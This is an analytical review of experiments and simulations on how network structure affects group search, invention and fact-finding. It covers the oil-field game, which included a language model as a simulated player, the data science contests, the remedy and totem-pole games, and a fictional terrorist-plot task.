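Both statistical programs did better in networks with short paths, even though they used the same formula in every network, copied more than people did, and had their simulated players end up in nearly the same location. Short paths can therefore help in this game without players changing their strategy or copying inexactly, though either may have contributed to the human result.

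The copying rates may overstate how much players imitated each other. Once a group has gathered in one place, a player who stays there also counts as copying, because her contacts were there in the previous round. The artificial players' rates were higher partly because they converged sooner.

The language model without the extra sentence showed no clear effect of path length, probably because its players almost always started in the same place. Their first guess was the exact centre of the map in 7,677 out of 7,680 cases, so sixteen players learned the value of a single location and had nothing to tell one another. Sixteen people would be very unlikely to all choose the same spot. Telling the model to start at random raised its average payoff by 9.44 points per round, far more than the difference between the best and worst networks, which was less than 3 points for any artificial player.

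The language model also seems to have copied less effectively. The correlation between how much players copied and how much they earned was 0.69 for people and between 0.87 and 0.90 for the programs, but only 0.25 for the language model, or 0.42 when its first guess was random. He and colleagues suggest that the model moves towards its contacts without giving enough weight to how well they are doing. They tested only one model with one set of instructions, so other models might well behave differently.

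### Faster or better?

Better-connected groups could have scored higher just because information spread through them faster, without finding better locations. Suppose a group's average score per round rises by 40 points during the game. If information travels one step per round, the groups with the longest paths make this gain 1.67 rounds later than those with the shortest paths, so each player scores 1.67 × 40 ≈ 67 fewer points. People copied on only about half of their turns, so a step may take closer to two rounds, which would raise the difference to about 134 points. The measured difference was 116 points, between these two estimates.

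Lazer and Friedman also predict that short-path groups will lead early, so the important question is whether long-path groups overtake them later. He and colleagues plotted how far each human network was above or below the average in each round. The shortest-path networks rose relative to the average and the longest-path networks fell, which gives no sign of overtaking, but the game lasted only fifteen rounds.

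By the final round, path length no longer had a statistically significant effect on the payoff of any type of artificial player. An extra step changed the final payoff by less than 0.3 points for every type. Players with shorter paths had found good locations sooner, but the others had caught up by the end. He and colleagues conclude that a longer game would shrink the measured advantage of shorter paths, because more of the rounds would come after the groups had converged.

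Long paths also showed no sign of becoming more useful on maps with more peaks, where Lazer and Friedman would expect them to. The two statistical programs were a poor test of this. Only the main hill rises above 85 points, and the programs averaged between 97 and 100 in the last round, so nearly all of their groups must have ended on that hill, leaving few that long paths could have helped. The language model is a better test because more of its groups may have settled on a lower hill. Even with random first guesses, it found a location worth at least 99 points in only 62 to 76% of games.

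## Why did less connected groups win the data science contests?

The less connected groups won because members of the better-connected groups quickly gathered on one fairly good solution, and the contest software gave them almost no way to leave it. Brackbill and Centola ran eight trials, each between a complete network and a ring in which everyone saw four neighbours. Seven trials had groups of ten and one had groups of twenty. The ring won all eight, as Lazer and Friedman's simulation predicts. But the software also made people search much as the simulated agents do, which limits what we can conclude from the wins about groups that search freely.

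### How the problems got their peaks

The software scored each participant's regression model, a formula that predicts one quantity from several others, by the Bayesian Information Criterion:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

Here L measures how well the model fits the data, k is the number of terms in the model, and n is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. The sales forecasting problem had 1,000 observations, so each extra variable added a penalty of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 points and was worth including only if the better fit lowered the score by more than that.

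Brackbill and Centola made the landscape rugged by mixing the variables together, replacing each one with a scaled sum of itself and the next. Suppose A, B and C are unrelated and equally variable, and participants must predict A using only A + B and B + C. A + B explains half the variation in A, and B + C explains none. Together they explain two thirds, because the model can use B + C to subtract some of the unwanted B. A participant who tries B + C without A + B will therefore get a worse score, although B + C may belong in the best model.

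The contest problems were only mildly rugged. A computer search of every possible model found between 9 and 16 local peaks per problem, including the best solution. If the scores of the 16,384 solutions were random, there would be about 1,092 peaks, since each solution would have a 1 in 15 chance of beating all 14 of its neighbours.

### What happened in the contests

On a score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best solution in the ring was on average 20% better than the best in the complete network. A ring that reached 0.90 when the complete network reached 0.75 would be 20% ahead, but its predictions would not be 20% more accurate. Four of the eight rings found the best possible solution, and no complete network did.

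After the first round, the complete networks had an average solution 69% better than the rings', because 64% of their members had immediately copied the best solution available. By round 8, however, 58% of ring members had a better solution than anyone in the paired complete network, and by the end 84% did. The rings also finished with the higher average in every trial.

The complete networks' early lead lasts longer if scores are added up across rounds. In *The Network Structure Of Collective Innovation*, a dissertation based on the same contests, Brackbill (2017) added up the groups' average scores this way and found that the rings did not overtake the complete networks until after round 13. The contests paid people for their final solution. If they had paid for every round, as the oil-field game did, the two kinds of group would have earned similar amounts over fifteen rounds.

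### Eight wins out of eight

Brackbill and Centola report p = 0.008 for both the best and the average solution, from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the eight differences by size and calculates how often chance alone would make them favour one side at least this strongly. One side wins all eight comparisons in only two of the 2^8 = 256 possible patterns of wins, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256 ≈ 0.008.

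The p-value therefore reflects only the consistency of the wins, so eight wins by 1% would have given the same figure. A single loss would have raised it to 0.016 if that was the smallest of the eight differences, and to about 0.20 if it was the largest.

Brackbill reports seven trials, with p = 0.02, and describes another separately as a robustness check because its participants could change several variables at once. In the published article, this is Trial 7 of eight, and Brackbill and Centola disclose its different rule in the supplement. Including it lowered the smallest possible p-value from 2/128 to 2/256 and raised the number of rings that found the best solution from three to four. The conclusion hardly depends on this trial, since the rings also won the other seven.

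A more serious limit is that the eight trials used only three data sets. One trial was about wine, two about the popularity of online news, and five about sales. The experimenters shuffled the order of the variables each time, but this doesn't change the landscape. All four rings that found the best solution were working on the sales data. The eight pairs are good evidence that the network mattered in these contests, but they cover only three problems, so they are weaker evidence for a claim about rugged problems in general.

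### The same effort over more ground

The rings found 36% more distinct solutions than the more connected networks, even though the share of decisions spent on exploring did not differ detectably between them (p = 0.95). Brackbill and Centola conclude that ring members were spread more widely over the landscape, so the same number of tries uncovered more solutions. The data don't support the alternative explanation that people in the rings explored more because they had fewer good solutions to copy.

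On the sales problem, each solution has 14 neighbours, one for each variable that a person can add or remove. If ten people hold the same solution and each tries a change at random every round, they will have tried roughly 11 of the 14 changes after two rounds and 12 or 13 after three. If the solution is a local peak, none of these changes improves it, and the remaining rounds are wasted. Ten people who hold ten different solutions have up to 140 changes to try.

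As expected, Brackbill found that models stayed more varied in the rings and good solutions spread more slowly. In the seven original trials, two members' models differed by an average of 4.4 variables in the rings and 2.8 in the complete networks. One round after someone found the group's eventual best solution, 76% of people in the complete networks held it, compared with 32% in the rings.

The explanation is convincing, but the similar exploration rates support it less than they appear to. Once a complete network had converged, its members had no better solution to copy, so they could only explore or keep the solution they had. The rates may therefore be a poor measure of how willing people were to explore when they could have copied a better solution instead.

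The count of distinct solutions has a different problem, because it includes only solutions that somebody adopted. The software let people keep a change only if it improved their score, so a group that kept improving would have a higher count for that reason alone. Some of the rings' extra variety may therefore be a result of their success, not a cause of it. The difference in counts has a p-value of 0.02. If the rings had led in all eight pairs, it would have been 0.008 again, so in at least one pair the ring must have won without finding more distinct solutions.

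The order of events in Trial 6 is better evidence, because the ring's variety came before its lead, as the theory requires. In the first two rounds, members of the complete network converged on a few middling solutions, while the ring's members held more varied and, on average, worse ones. By round 5, most of the ring's members had surpassed the complete network's best solution.

### How much did the software decide?

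The contest rules closely follow those of Lazer and Friedman's simulation.

| | Simulated agent | Contest participant |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour has a better solution | Always copies the best one | Can copy or explore; a pop-up box points out the better model |
| No neighbour has a better solution | Changes one digit at random | Can add or remove one variable, with charts suggesting which |
| The change makes the score worse | Returns to the old solution | The software restores the old solution |

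The last rule matters most, because it means a person at a local peak can't move unless a contact finds something better. If all ten members of a group hold the same local peak, the group is stuck permanently, however skilled or adventurous they are. This follows from the rules, so it isn't evidence of how people behave. A statistician working normally could accept a worse model for a few minutes because she suspected that two further changes would make it better.

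The experiment let people decide whether to copy, so the complete networks would not have converged so quickly if most people had preferred their own ideas. About a quarter of people in the complete networks did not copy the best solution in the round after somebody found it.

Brackbill explains that the pop-up boxes were partly meant to reduce "failure to copy", because the two networks would perform alike if nobody copied. This was a sensible way to make an effect easier to detect, but it also encouraged copying, the behaviour that is supposed to harm complete networks. The rings' advantage may therefore not be the same size in groups without such prompts.

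These choices matter because the best network depended on how agents used their contacts in simulations by Barkoczi and Galesic and by Akçakır and colleagues. Contest participants could copy a better model, but they could not discuss one or combine two people's ideas in one move. From both simulations, one would therefore expect the rings to win, and the result can't show that they would also win if people could work together.

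### The leaderboard

Brackbill and Centola showed people in the complete networks a leaderboard of only the group's four best solutions, so that they had the same amount of information to process as ring members, who saw their four neighbours' solutions. This answers the objection that people in the complete networks did worse because they had too much to read.

But it also meant that everyone in a complete network saw much the same four leaders, while each ring member saw a different set of four people. This would affect a person who sometimes copies the fifth-best solution, but not an agent that always copies the best one, since the best one is always on the board.

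*Better than best* (2023) adapts Lazer and Friedman's model and compares agents that copy the best solution they can see with agents that copy any solution better than their own. The first rule can leave a group stuck with a poor solution, while the second preserves variety for some time, provided that agents don't copy too often. A board showing four leaders leaves some room for the second rule, but less than a full list would, especially in the groups of twenty, where it hid 15 of each person's 19 contacts. The contests compared a shared ranking of leaders with a local view. A complete network in which people could browse everybody's work might have done somewhat better.

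### Would freer search have changed the result?

Brackbill and Centola defend the software's restrictions as a deliberate choice. They say the restrictions represent settings where people face strong pressure to show improvement at every step, such as businesses that expect continual progress or professions where a risky new method could lead to a lawsuit. They also cite research suggesting that people and organisations usually search by making small changes.

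This is a good defence of a narrow claim. *The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022) makes a much broader one, that slower communication improves collective intelligence on complex tasks. Scientists can usually keep a worse-performing idea for a month, so the broader claim needs evidence from people who are allowed to do the same.

Centola also suggests that the oil-field game gave a different result partly because its players were not comparable to professional researchers. But expertise probably did not make the difference. The contest participants who answered a voluntary question had taken an average of three college-level statistics courses (standard deviation 3.6), so many had probably taken only one or two. Even an expert also had few ways in the software to depart from the simulated agents' rules.

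To test whether the restrictions mattered, Brackbill and Centola ran simulations in which 100 agents searched a landscape with 14 digits for 50 rounds. In each round, an agent might jump to a random solution, even if it was no better. Complete networks did best when 5% of moves were random jumps, but still worse than the less connected networks. With more jumps, the gap narrowed as both came to rely mostly on random search.

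These simulations are a weak test of the rule that returned people to their old solutions. An agent that jumps to a poor solution will normally copy a better neighbour in the next round and so return to where the group was. A jump therefore helps the group only if it lands on a good solution immediately, which is unlikely among 16,384 solutions. Getting off a local peak by small steps requires somebody to accept a worse solution and work on it for several rounds while ignoring better ones. The simulated agents never do this, and most contest participants were not allowed to.

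Trial 7 is more informative because it involved people. Participants could change as many variables as they liked before submitting a model, so they could jump from one peak to another. They changed several variables at once in 38% of their attempts to explore, and the ring still won. These larger changes succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 19.4% for single changes, which Brackbill and Centola take as a sign that small steps are better. But these rates are averages over the whole contest. At a local peak a single change never succeeds, so larger changes could help a group escape even if they rarely succeed.

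Trial 7 was also only one pair, which the ring would have won half the time by chance. It is also unclear what the trial compared. According to one chapter of Brackbill's dissertation, both groups could change more than one variable at a time, but according to another, the complete network could and the rings could not.

Brackbill and Centola argue that a longer contest would have helped only the rings, since the complete networks were already stuck and some rings were still improving. That is right under their rules, which kept people from leaving a local peak. Without that restriction, groups in the complete networks might also have used the extra time to find a better one.

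Brackbill also simulated what happens when agents ignore a better solution 25% of the time, about the rate seen in the complete networks. The complete networks improved, but the best solution found was still better in the rings, in groups of 10, 100 and 1,000. In the larger groups, however, the complete networks now had the better average solution after fifteen rounds. This is partly because a discovery on such a ring spreads at most two places in each direction per round, so in fifteen rounds it can reach no more than 60 other agents, even in a group of 1,000.

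## What happens when inventions build on earlier inventions?

When inventions build on earlier ones, a group can do better if its members spend some time apart, because they may then develop different inventions that somebody can later combine. In the main experiment, seven of twelve partly connected groups combined two lines of invention, and none of the twelve fully connected groups did. But small, separate groups lose difficult skills more easily. In several experiments where skills were hard to learn, people did better when they could learn from more people.

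In the oil-field game and the data science contests, every solution was possible from the start, but many inventions become possible only after others. A bench vise combines a screw with a lever, so nobody could have made one before both existed. Researchers call combining existing inventions into a new one "recombination." A group in Lazer and Friedman's simulation needs only the best solution, but recombination gives a group another reason to keep several in use, because it may need to combine two of them.

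The question comes from anthropologists trying to explain why some societies developed more complex tools than others. A common answer is that large, well-connected populations spread and preserve good ideas.

### Two lines of invention

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students in Montpellier, in 24 groups of six, to develop a remedy against a virtual virus. Each student had 72 trials. In every trial, a player had 25 seconds to combine three ingredients and then learned the remedy's score. Pay depended on a player's total score over all trials, as in the oil-field game.

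Players started with six ingredients and could use the same one more than once, which allows 56 different remedies. Without telling the players, the experimenters divided the ingredients into two types of three, worth 6, 8 and 10 points within each type. The score of a remedy was

score = (1 + 0.5α) × (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)/β

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the values of the three ingredients. The number α is 0 if all three are the same ingredient, 1 if the remedy contains two different ingredients, and 2 if it contains three. The number β is 1 if all the ingredients are of one type and 2 if the remedy mixes types.

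A remedy made from the ingredients worth 6, 8 and 10 of one type scores (1 + 0.5 × 2) × (6 + 8 + 10)/1 = 48. Replacing the 6 with the 10 of the other type raises the total value of the ingredients, but mixing types halves the score, leaving 2 × 28/2 = 28. The landscape therefore starts with two equally high peaks, one for each type.

Each of these two remedies gives the player a new ingredient, called A1 or B1. A1 is worth 15 points, and any remedy that contains it also gets a bonus of 43.2 points, which is 90% of the best score on the level below. Even a remedy made of three doses of A1 alone scores 45 + 43.2 = 88.2 points. The best remedy made with A1 yields A2, and the best one made with A2 yields A3. The B line works the same way.

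A player who has A1 has little reason to look for B1. The remedy that yields B1 scores only 48, about 40 points less than she can get by repeating A1, and B1 is worth no more than A1 once she has it. Combining the two lines helps only after the third level. The best remedy that contains A3 also needs B3, so a group that has followed only one line can't make it. The bonus for combining A3 and B3 is 150% of the best score below instead of 90%.

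### Three pairs and their visitors

After every trial, players in the complete networks saw what the other five had made, its score, and whether it had produced a new ingredient. They could also look up how to make any ingredient another player had discovered.

The partly connected groups consisted of three pairs. For the first 36 trials, each player saw only their partner's work. Then one player joined another pair for three trials and returned to their own partner for the next three, before another player made a visit. Each of the six players made one visit, so this cycle filled the remaining 36 trials. A player obtained an ingredient by making the remedy that yields it, so a three-trial visit was just long enough to copy a whole line from A1 to A3.

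| | Complete networks | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached A3 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 11 of 12 (91.7%) |
| Reached B3 | 4 of 12 (33.3%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |
| Reached both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 (58.3%) |
| Reached neither | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

All seven groups that reached both ingredients went on to combine them.

The difference between 0 and 7 successful groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose that the same seven of the 24 groups would have succeeded in either treatment. Seven groups can be chosen from 24 in 346,104 ways, and in only 792 of these are all seven among the twelve partly connected groups, which gives a probability of about 0.0023. Counting the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles this to about 0.005.

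The complete networks were ahead early in the game, as Lazer and Friedman's simulation predicts. In almost 70% of cases, participants adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so most of a complete network was soon building on the same discovery. These groups found their best remedy after 35 trials on average and made no further progress in the second half of the game. The partly connected groups overtook them after the visits began, so the complete networks would have come out ahead if the game had lasted only 36 trials.

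The counts also support the idea that one line crowded out the other. In the complete networks, six groups reached A3 and four reached B3, but none reached both. If reaching A3 and reaching B3 had been unrelated, the chance of no overlap would have been only 3%. Seven of the partly connected groups reached both, about as many as expected if the two lines did not interfere.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of isolation from the effect of having few contacts, since players in pairs saw one person at a time and players in complete networks saw five. It also can't show how often real inventions need two separate lines, because Derex and Boyd designed the game to reward combining them. They point out that players in the oil-field game could leave a poor hill in one move.

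The result comes from twelve groups per treatment, all made up of students in one city. Derex's list of publications up to 2025 has no title that mentions a replication, although other researchers may have attempted one.

### Why five of the groups failed

In three of the five partly connected groups that did not combine the lines, all three pairs had followed the same line, so visitors had nothing new to bring. About this many would be expected by chance, because if each pair chose between the two lines at random, all three would choose the same one in a quarter of groups, or three out of twelve. Players may also have preferred the A line because they tended to combine warm-coloured ingredients, and a shared preference makes it more likely that all three pairs follow the same line.

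In the other two groups, the pairs had started on different lines, but the visits came too early. The pair that had made less progress saw that another pair was scoring more and switched to its line. The whole group then converged on one line before anyone had reached the third level of both lines. Contact therefore caused premature convergence in these groups too, though later than in the complete networks.

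Splitting people into more and smaller units would have reduced the risk of everyone choosing the same line. If six people working alone each chose by tossing a coin, they would all pick the same line only 3% of the time. But a person working alone has nobody to learn from, which was a severe handicap in an earlier game by the same researchers.

### Totem poles and changing partners

In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) gave 300 students in Arizona 45 minutes to build virtual totem poles. Players combined simple resources into tools, and tools into better tools. For example, they could make an axe from a stone tool, a string and a bough, then use it to cut a log for the pole. Even the simplest log required at least eight inventions. Each of the four conditions below had 60 participants.

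| How people worked | Built a totem pole | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 18% | 181 |
| Complete network of three | 70% | 774 |
| Complete network of six | 87% | 1,461 |
| Six people in three pairs, with new partners every three minutes | 100% | 1,275 |

People in groups did far better than people working alone, and groups of six did better than groups of three. But connecting the six only in pairs did not significantly change the average score (p = 0.34).

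Derex and Boyd nevertheless conclude that large, partly connected populations are best at producing complex inventions, because everyone in the paired condition built a totem pole. This is weak evidence, because the 13% who failed in the complete networks were eight people, who could all have come from two of the ten groups. The best totem pole in the experiment, worth 6,526 points, must also have come from a complete network. The standard deviation of scores in the paired condition was only 162, too small for them to include a score that high, and nobody in the other conditions scored more than the best person working alone, who got 1,250.

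The result probably differed partly because the pairs never stayed apart for long. Over 45 minutes, each player spent an average of nine minutes with each of the other five, so the group shared most discoveries before its members could develop separate lines of invention.

Players also gave up less by exploring in this game. Making an axe required several separate inventions, so the game involved recombination too, but failed attempts didn't lower a player's score and every new item added 15 points. A player with a string had no reason to avoid working on a stone tool. In the remedy game, working on the other line meant giving up a good score in every trial. This suggests that recombination alone doesn't put complete networks at a disadvantage, and that they fall behind when the first successful line also makes people unwilling to start another.

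### How much separation is best?

In the remedy game, the experimenters did not vary the number of pairs (three) or the length of isolation (36 trials). Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, used a simulation to study how much a population should be divided. They split 600 agents into 1, 5, 10 or 60 equal groups. In the simulation, inventions form a branching tree in which each one leads to two more complex ones, and an invention's level is the number of steps needed to reach it.

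In each time step, an agent has a 0.5% chance of inventing something, and it always builds on the most complex invention it has. It then copies what the others in its group know. Each level of an invention has a 20% chance of getting lost during copying, so an agent copies an invention of level C intact with probability 0.8^C. Finally, each agent has a 1% chance of spending the next step in another group.

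The model also makes invention depend on variety. To improve on an invention of level C, an agent must know at least C^r different inventions. If r is 1, an agent at level 5 needs 5, which it already knows from following its own line. If r is 1.3, it needs about 8, and if r is 1.6, about 13. In both of these cases, it must have learned some of them from agents on other lines.

When r was 1, a single group of 600 produced the most complex inventions, because dividing it only slowed the spread of ideas and made them easier to lose. Five groups of 120 did best when r was 1.3, and ten groups of 60 did best when r was 1.6. Sixty groups of ten never did best, even though they had the most opportunities to diverge.

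The very small groups failed because they could not keep complex inventions. An agent copies a level-15 invention correctly only 0.8^15 = 3.5% of the time. If one agent has such an invention, the chance that at least one other agent copies it correctly in a given step is 28% in a group of ten, 88% in a group of 60, and practically 100% in a group of 600. Very small groups were also less varied than one might expect, because they stayed near the bottom of the tree, where few different inventions exist.

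The best number of groups is therefore the smallest that still supplies enough variety for invention to continue. Dividing people further makes loss more likely and brings no benefit. When Derex and colleagues raised the chance of a visit between groups from 1% to 10%, the groups became alike and their inventions less complex. Separation creates variety only if groups invent faster than they learn of each other's inventions. Two of the failed groups in the remedy game did not meet this condition.

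The model shows that a trade-off can exist, but not where the optimum lies for a real community. Whether any separation helps depends on r, which nobody measured from real inventions. The model also assumes that invention needs variety, so the simulation is not evidence that it does.

In a later simulation that placed the remedy game's inventions in contact networks recorded among hunter-gatherers, the networks' sparse, clustered structure sped up invention. Derex and Mesoudi (2020), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, object that this simulation left out the loss of inventions. They write that without loss, restricting the flow of information necessarily helps. This claim is too strong, because restriction slowed groups down in the first half of the remedy game. But their objection about leaving out loss also applies to the remedy game itself, where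 players could look up a recipe with a click and could not lose it.

### When skills are hard to learn

Tasmania is the standard example of lost skills. Its people apparently stopped making bone tools and warm clothing after the island separated from mainland Australia some 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in which such skills are lost because the population that shares knowledge becomes too small.

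In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. The typical learner falls short by an amount α, but learners vary, by an amount that depends on β, and a few surpass their model. For the bell-like distribution that Henrich uses, the average difference between the best learner and the person they all copied is

−α + β × (ln N + 0.577)

If α is 4.5 times β, for example, the best of 20 learners falls short of the model by about 0.9β on average, so skill declines from one generation to the next. The best of 100 learners surpasses the model by about 0.7β on average, so skill grows. The population needs about 51 learners to maintain its skills. With more learners, there are more chances for somebody to match or surpass the model, even if nobody invents anything on purpose.

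*Sociality influences cultural complexity* (Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues, 2014) tested the related idea that having more people to learn from helps, using chains of participants in which each "generation" learned from the one before. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, an overview of this research, the experiment compared newcomers who could learn from one predecessor with groups of five newcomers who could learn from five.

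In the first of two experiments, participants had to learn image-editing software. Those with five people to learn from improved over ten generations, while those with one did not. The second experiment began with people trained as experts in tying knots. Skill declined over the generations, and it declined faster among those with only one person to learn from. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five people to learn from performed better than those with one.

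In these experiments, better-connected people did better both when the group had to build up a skill and when it only had to maintain one. If each learner has only one person to learn from, any step she misses is lost to the rest of the chain. A learner with five people to learn from can pick up from one what another got wrong. However, the five learners in a generation all see the same five predecessors, so their results aren't independent, and the number of participants overstates the strength of the evidence.

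### Arrowheads and fishing nets

In 2013, Derex, Marie-Pauline Beugin and two colleagues studied skill loss in groups of different sizes. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* describes the design. The researchers showed 366 male students a video of how to draw an arrowhead or a fishing net on a computer, then put them in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 for 15 trials. A net could bring in more virtual food than an arrowhead but was harder to draw. After each trial, players saw the others' scores and had 40 seconds to study how they had made their tools.

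Larger groups were more likely to improve their tools and to keep both kinds in use. The published figures imply that there were 15 groups of two and 12 of each larger size. The table shows the share of groups in which nobody was still making nets at the end. The last column shows the share expected if each person had an 80% chance of ending up with arrowheads, regardless of group size. The 80% estimate comes from *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014).

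| Group size | Nobody making nets at the end | Expected from numbers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 64% |
| 4 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 41% |
| 8 | 2 of 12 (17%) | 17% |
| 16 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 3% |

The two columns are close, so larger groups seem to have kept the net mainly because they contained more people who might draw it. *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) argued from the same data that larger groups performed worse. Derex replied that individuals in larger groups were more likely to make nets, but that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Neither side has strong evidence about individuals. Larger groups did keep the net more often, though, and this matters wherever one remaining expert is enough to teach the rest.

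This experiment is more informative about group size than about network structure, because everyone in a group could learn from everyone else. It didn't test whether sixteen people should form one group or eight separate pairs. If pairs lose the net 53% of the time, the chance that all eight pairs lose it is 0.53^8, or less than 1%. The skill would probably survive in at least one pair, but about half of the pairs would lose it and could not relearn it. Over a longer period the remaining pairs might lose it one after another, whereas a connected group can recover as long as one member still has the skill.

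### Choosing whom to learn from

Having more people to learn from does not always help with difficult skills. Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments that support a benefit of larger groups, but they also discuss a paper aeroplane experiment that does not. Participants in that experiment learned from one, two or four earlier participants, and flight distances improved only among those who learned from one. Derex and Mesoudi reply that participants who learned from several people could not concentrate on the best one, because they had to watch each for a minute and a half, in random order.

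A much larger experiment strengthens this reply. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning*, 3,450 people tried to put unknown sequences of numbers in order and passed their methods on over twelve generations. Complex methods survived when people could choose whom to learn from. When they could not, these methods often died out, and the population settled on simpler ones that worked less well but were easier to pass on.

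Choosing to learn from the most successful person also led groups with complete networks in the remedy game to follow a single line of development. This habit can therefore preserve a difficult skill, but it can also remove an alternative that the group will later need.

Derex and Mesoudi suggest that the best network may depend on how hard an invention is to learn. Dense networks might be best for skills that take repeated practice and many demonstrations, while sparse ones might be best for inventions that people can copy easily and whose value they can judge at once. The knot and remedy experiments fit this description, but they also differ in many other ways. The knot-tyers had no second line of invention to combine with the first, so variety was less useful to them. The remedy makers saw exact scores, so they did not need to ask several people whether a new idea worked.

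## Which networks help when the facts are scattered among the members?

A group whose members each hold different facts often does better with one person in the middle who hears from everyone. Researchers found this with simple puzzles in the 1950s, and again in a large online experiment in which the early clues pointed to the wrong suspect. When a group is made up of tight clusters, its members spend less effort finding the same facts twice, but they also propose fewer explanations of what the facts mean.

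In the oil-field game and the data science contests, one person could have found the best solution alone, and anyone who saw a better score could copy the solution that earned it. When facts are scattered among its members, a group has to bring them together and somebody has to work out what they imply, often without a score to show whether the answer is right.

### Wheels, chains and circles

Alex Bavelas and Harold Leavitt ran the first laboratory experiments on communication networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1950. In a typical task, five people each had a card with several symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol on every card. Each person could send messages only to the members they were linked to in the assigned network.

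In a wheel, one person at the hub has a tie to each of the other four, who have no ties to one another. In a chain, the five people form a line, and a circle adds a tie between the two ends. Leavitt found that groups in the wheel were the fastest, while groups in the circle were slower and made the most errors. The chain fell in between. But people enjoyed the work more in the circle than in the wheel, where mainly the person at the hub enjoyed it.

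The wheel helps because its members don't need to plan who writes to whom, since four of the five can write only to the hub. Information can travel faster in a complete network, but only with such a plan. Suppose that everyone can send one message per minute. In a complete network of five, everyone could know everything after three minutes if all five sent the right messages in the right order, but strangers have no plan for doing this. In a wheel, the hub needs one minute to receive the other four people's facts and four more to send each of them the answer, for a total of five minutes and eight messages. According to Shore and colleagues, Harold Guetzkow and Herbert Simon (1955) argued similarly that a wheel makes it almost certain that one person receives all the information and can pass it on.

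Decentralised groups seemed to do better on complex tasks. Marvin Shaw argued this in 1954 and found the same pattern when he reviewed 36 experiments ten years later. According to the summary of his review in *Shared language in the team network-performance association* (Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt, 2023), centralised groups did better at finding a common symbol, and decentralised groups did better at mathematical problems, sentence completion and discussion. A likely reason is that the person at the hub can only read and answer so much. When a problem needs a lot of thought, the other members have to wait for that person and can't check his or her reasoning with each other.

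Mauk Mulder found in 1960, however, that centralised groups eventually did better on hard problems too, once they had developed a way of making decisions through the hub. Shaw's decentralised groups may therefore have done better partly because the experiments ended before the centralised groups had learned to use their network.

The early experiments also restricted each message to one recipient. In a meeting or a group chat, one message reaches everybody, so a well-connected group can share its facts without a plan. Shore and colleagues think this difference is probably why later experiments found more benefit in dense ties.

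Many of those later experiments used a colouring problem that Michael Kearns, Siddharth Suri and Nick Montfort gave to groups of people in 2006. Each person chooses the colour of one point in a network, and in the usual version the group succeeds when no two neighbours have the same colour. This is a coordination task because whether a colour is good or bad depends only on what the neighbours choose.

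Groups generally do better at such tasks when their networks are denser. Suppose Ann's neighbour Bob also has a red neighbour and a blue one. If Ann can see them, she knows to leave green for Bob. Otherwise she may choose green herself, and both of them will have to start again. People in a cluster can see many of their neighbours' neighbours, because these are also their own neighbours.

### Sixteen people and a terrorist plot

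Knowing what others are doing can only help in the colouring problem, but knowing what others think may lead people to think the same. Shore and colleagues therefore expected clustering to help groups find facts but discourage them from forming different theories. They tested this with their fictional terrorist plot, where they could measure the facts groups found separately from the theories they formed. This is impossible in most of the other experiments. For example, an oil field's location and payoff are both a fact about the map and a solution to the problem.

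Each group of sixteen had 25 minutes to work out who would attack, what the target was, in which country, and when. They had to piece the answers together from a set of 69 to 83 facts, some of which were useless or misleading. Each question took between 2 and 10 facts to settle, with a median of 5. Everyone started with two facts and could search for more by keyword once a minute. People could send a fact to any or all of their contacts, add a note to it, and see the answers their contacts had entered.

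Participants earned 15 cents per minute for each of the four questions while their entered answer was correct. This gave them a reason to enter a theory as soon as they had one and to change it when new facts came in. Nobody knew for certain during the game whether an answer was correct.

The experimenters assigned each group at random to one of four networks. The caveman network had four cliques with a few ties between them. The hierarchy also had four cliques, arranged around a centre. To make the "rewired caveman" network, the experimenters removed some of the ties inside the cliques and added shortcuts across the group. The last was a ring in which everyone had two contacts.

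| Network | Average contacts per person | Steps between the most distant pair | Clustering | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveman | 3.5 | 5 | 0.67 | 17 |
| Hierarchy | 3.4 | 5 | 0.73 | 11 |
| Rewired caveman | 3.6 | 3 | 0.30 | 14 |
| Ring | 2 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The best comparison is between the caveman network and its rewired version, because people in both had about the same number of contacts. The ring differs from the other networks in several ways at once, so it is harder to tell which difference explains its results.

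To measure the search for facts, Shore and colleagues counted the different facts a group found and how often, on average, it found each one. For theories, they counted the different answers a group entered, after merging those that meant the same thing, such as "power plant" and "electric power plant". They counted an answer as copied if a person looked at a contact's answers and then entered one of them as her next answer within ten minutes.

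### Fewer duplicates and fewer theories

The next table gives the estimates for groups playing for the first time with the first of three sets of facts. Pay is the total for all sixteen members, with a maximum of 960 cents per minute.

| | Caveman | Hierarchy | Rewired caveman | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts found by searching, including repeats | 267 | 269 | 274 | 313 |
| Times the group found each fact | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
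| Different theories entered | 35 | 36 | 41 | 41 |
| Pay of the whole group, cents per minute | 392 | 366 | 356 | 326 |

Groups in the rewired network found each fact 5% more often than groups in the caveman network (p = 0.017), and groups in the ring did so 19% more often (p < 0.001). People in the caveman network's cliques could see what the others in their clique had already found, so they looked for something else without anyone telling them to.

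Dividing the table's first row by the second gives roughly 65 to 67 different facts in every network, out of at most 83, so the clustered groups didn't discover noticeably more. They reached about the same total with less duplicated work, though the caveman network and its rewired version differed little even in duplication. Shore and colleagues describe the result as clustering leading groups to more diverse information, but the table suggests a more modest conclusion. Clustering might matter more if there were thousands of facts and no group came close to finding them all.

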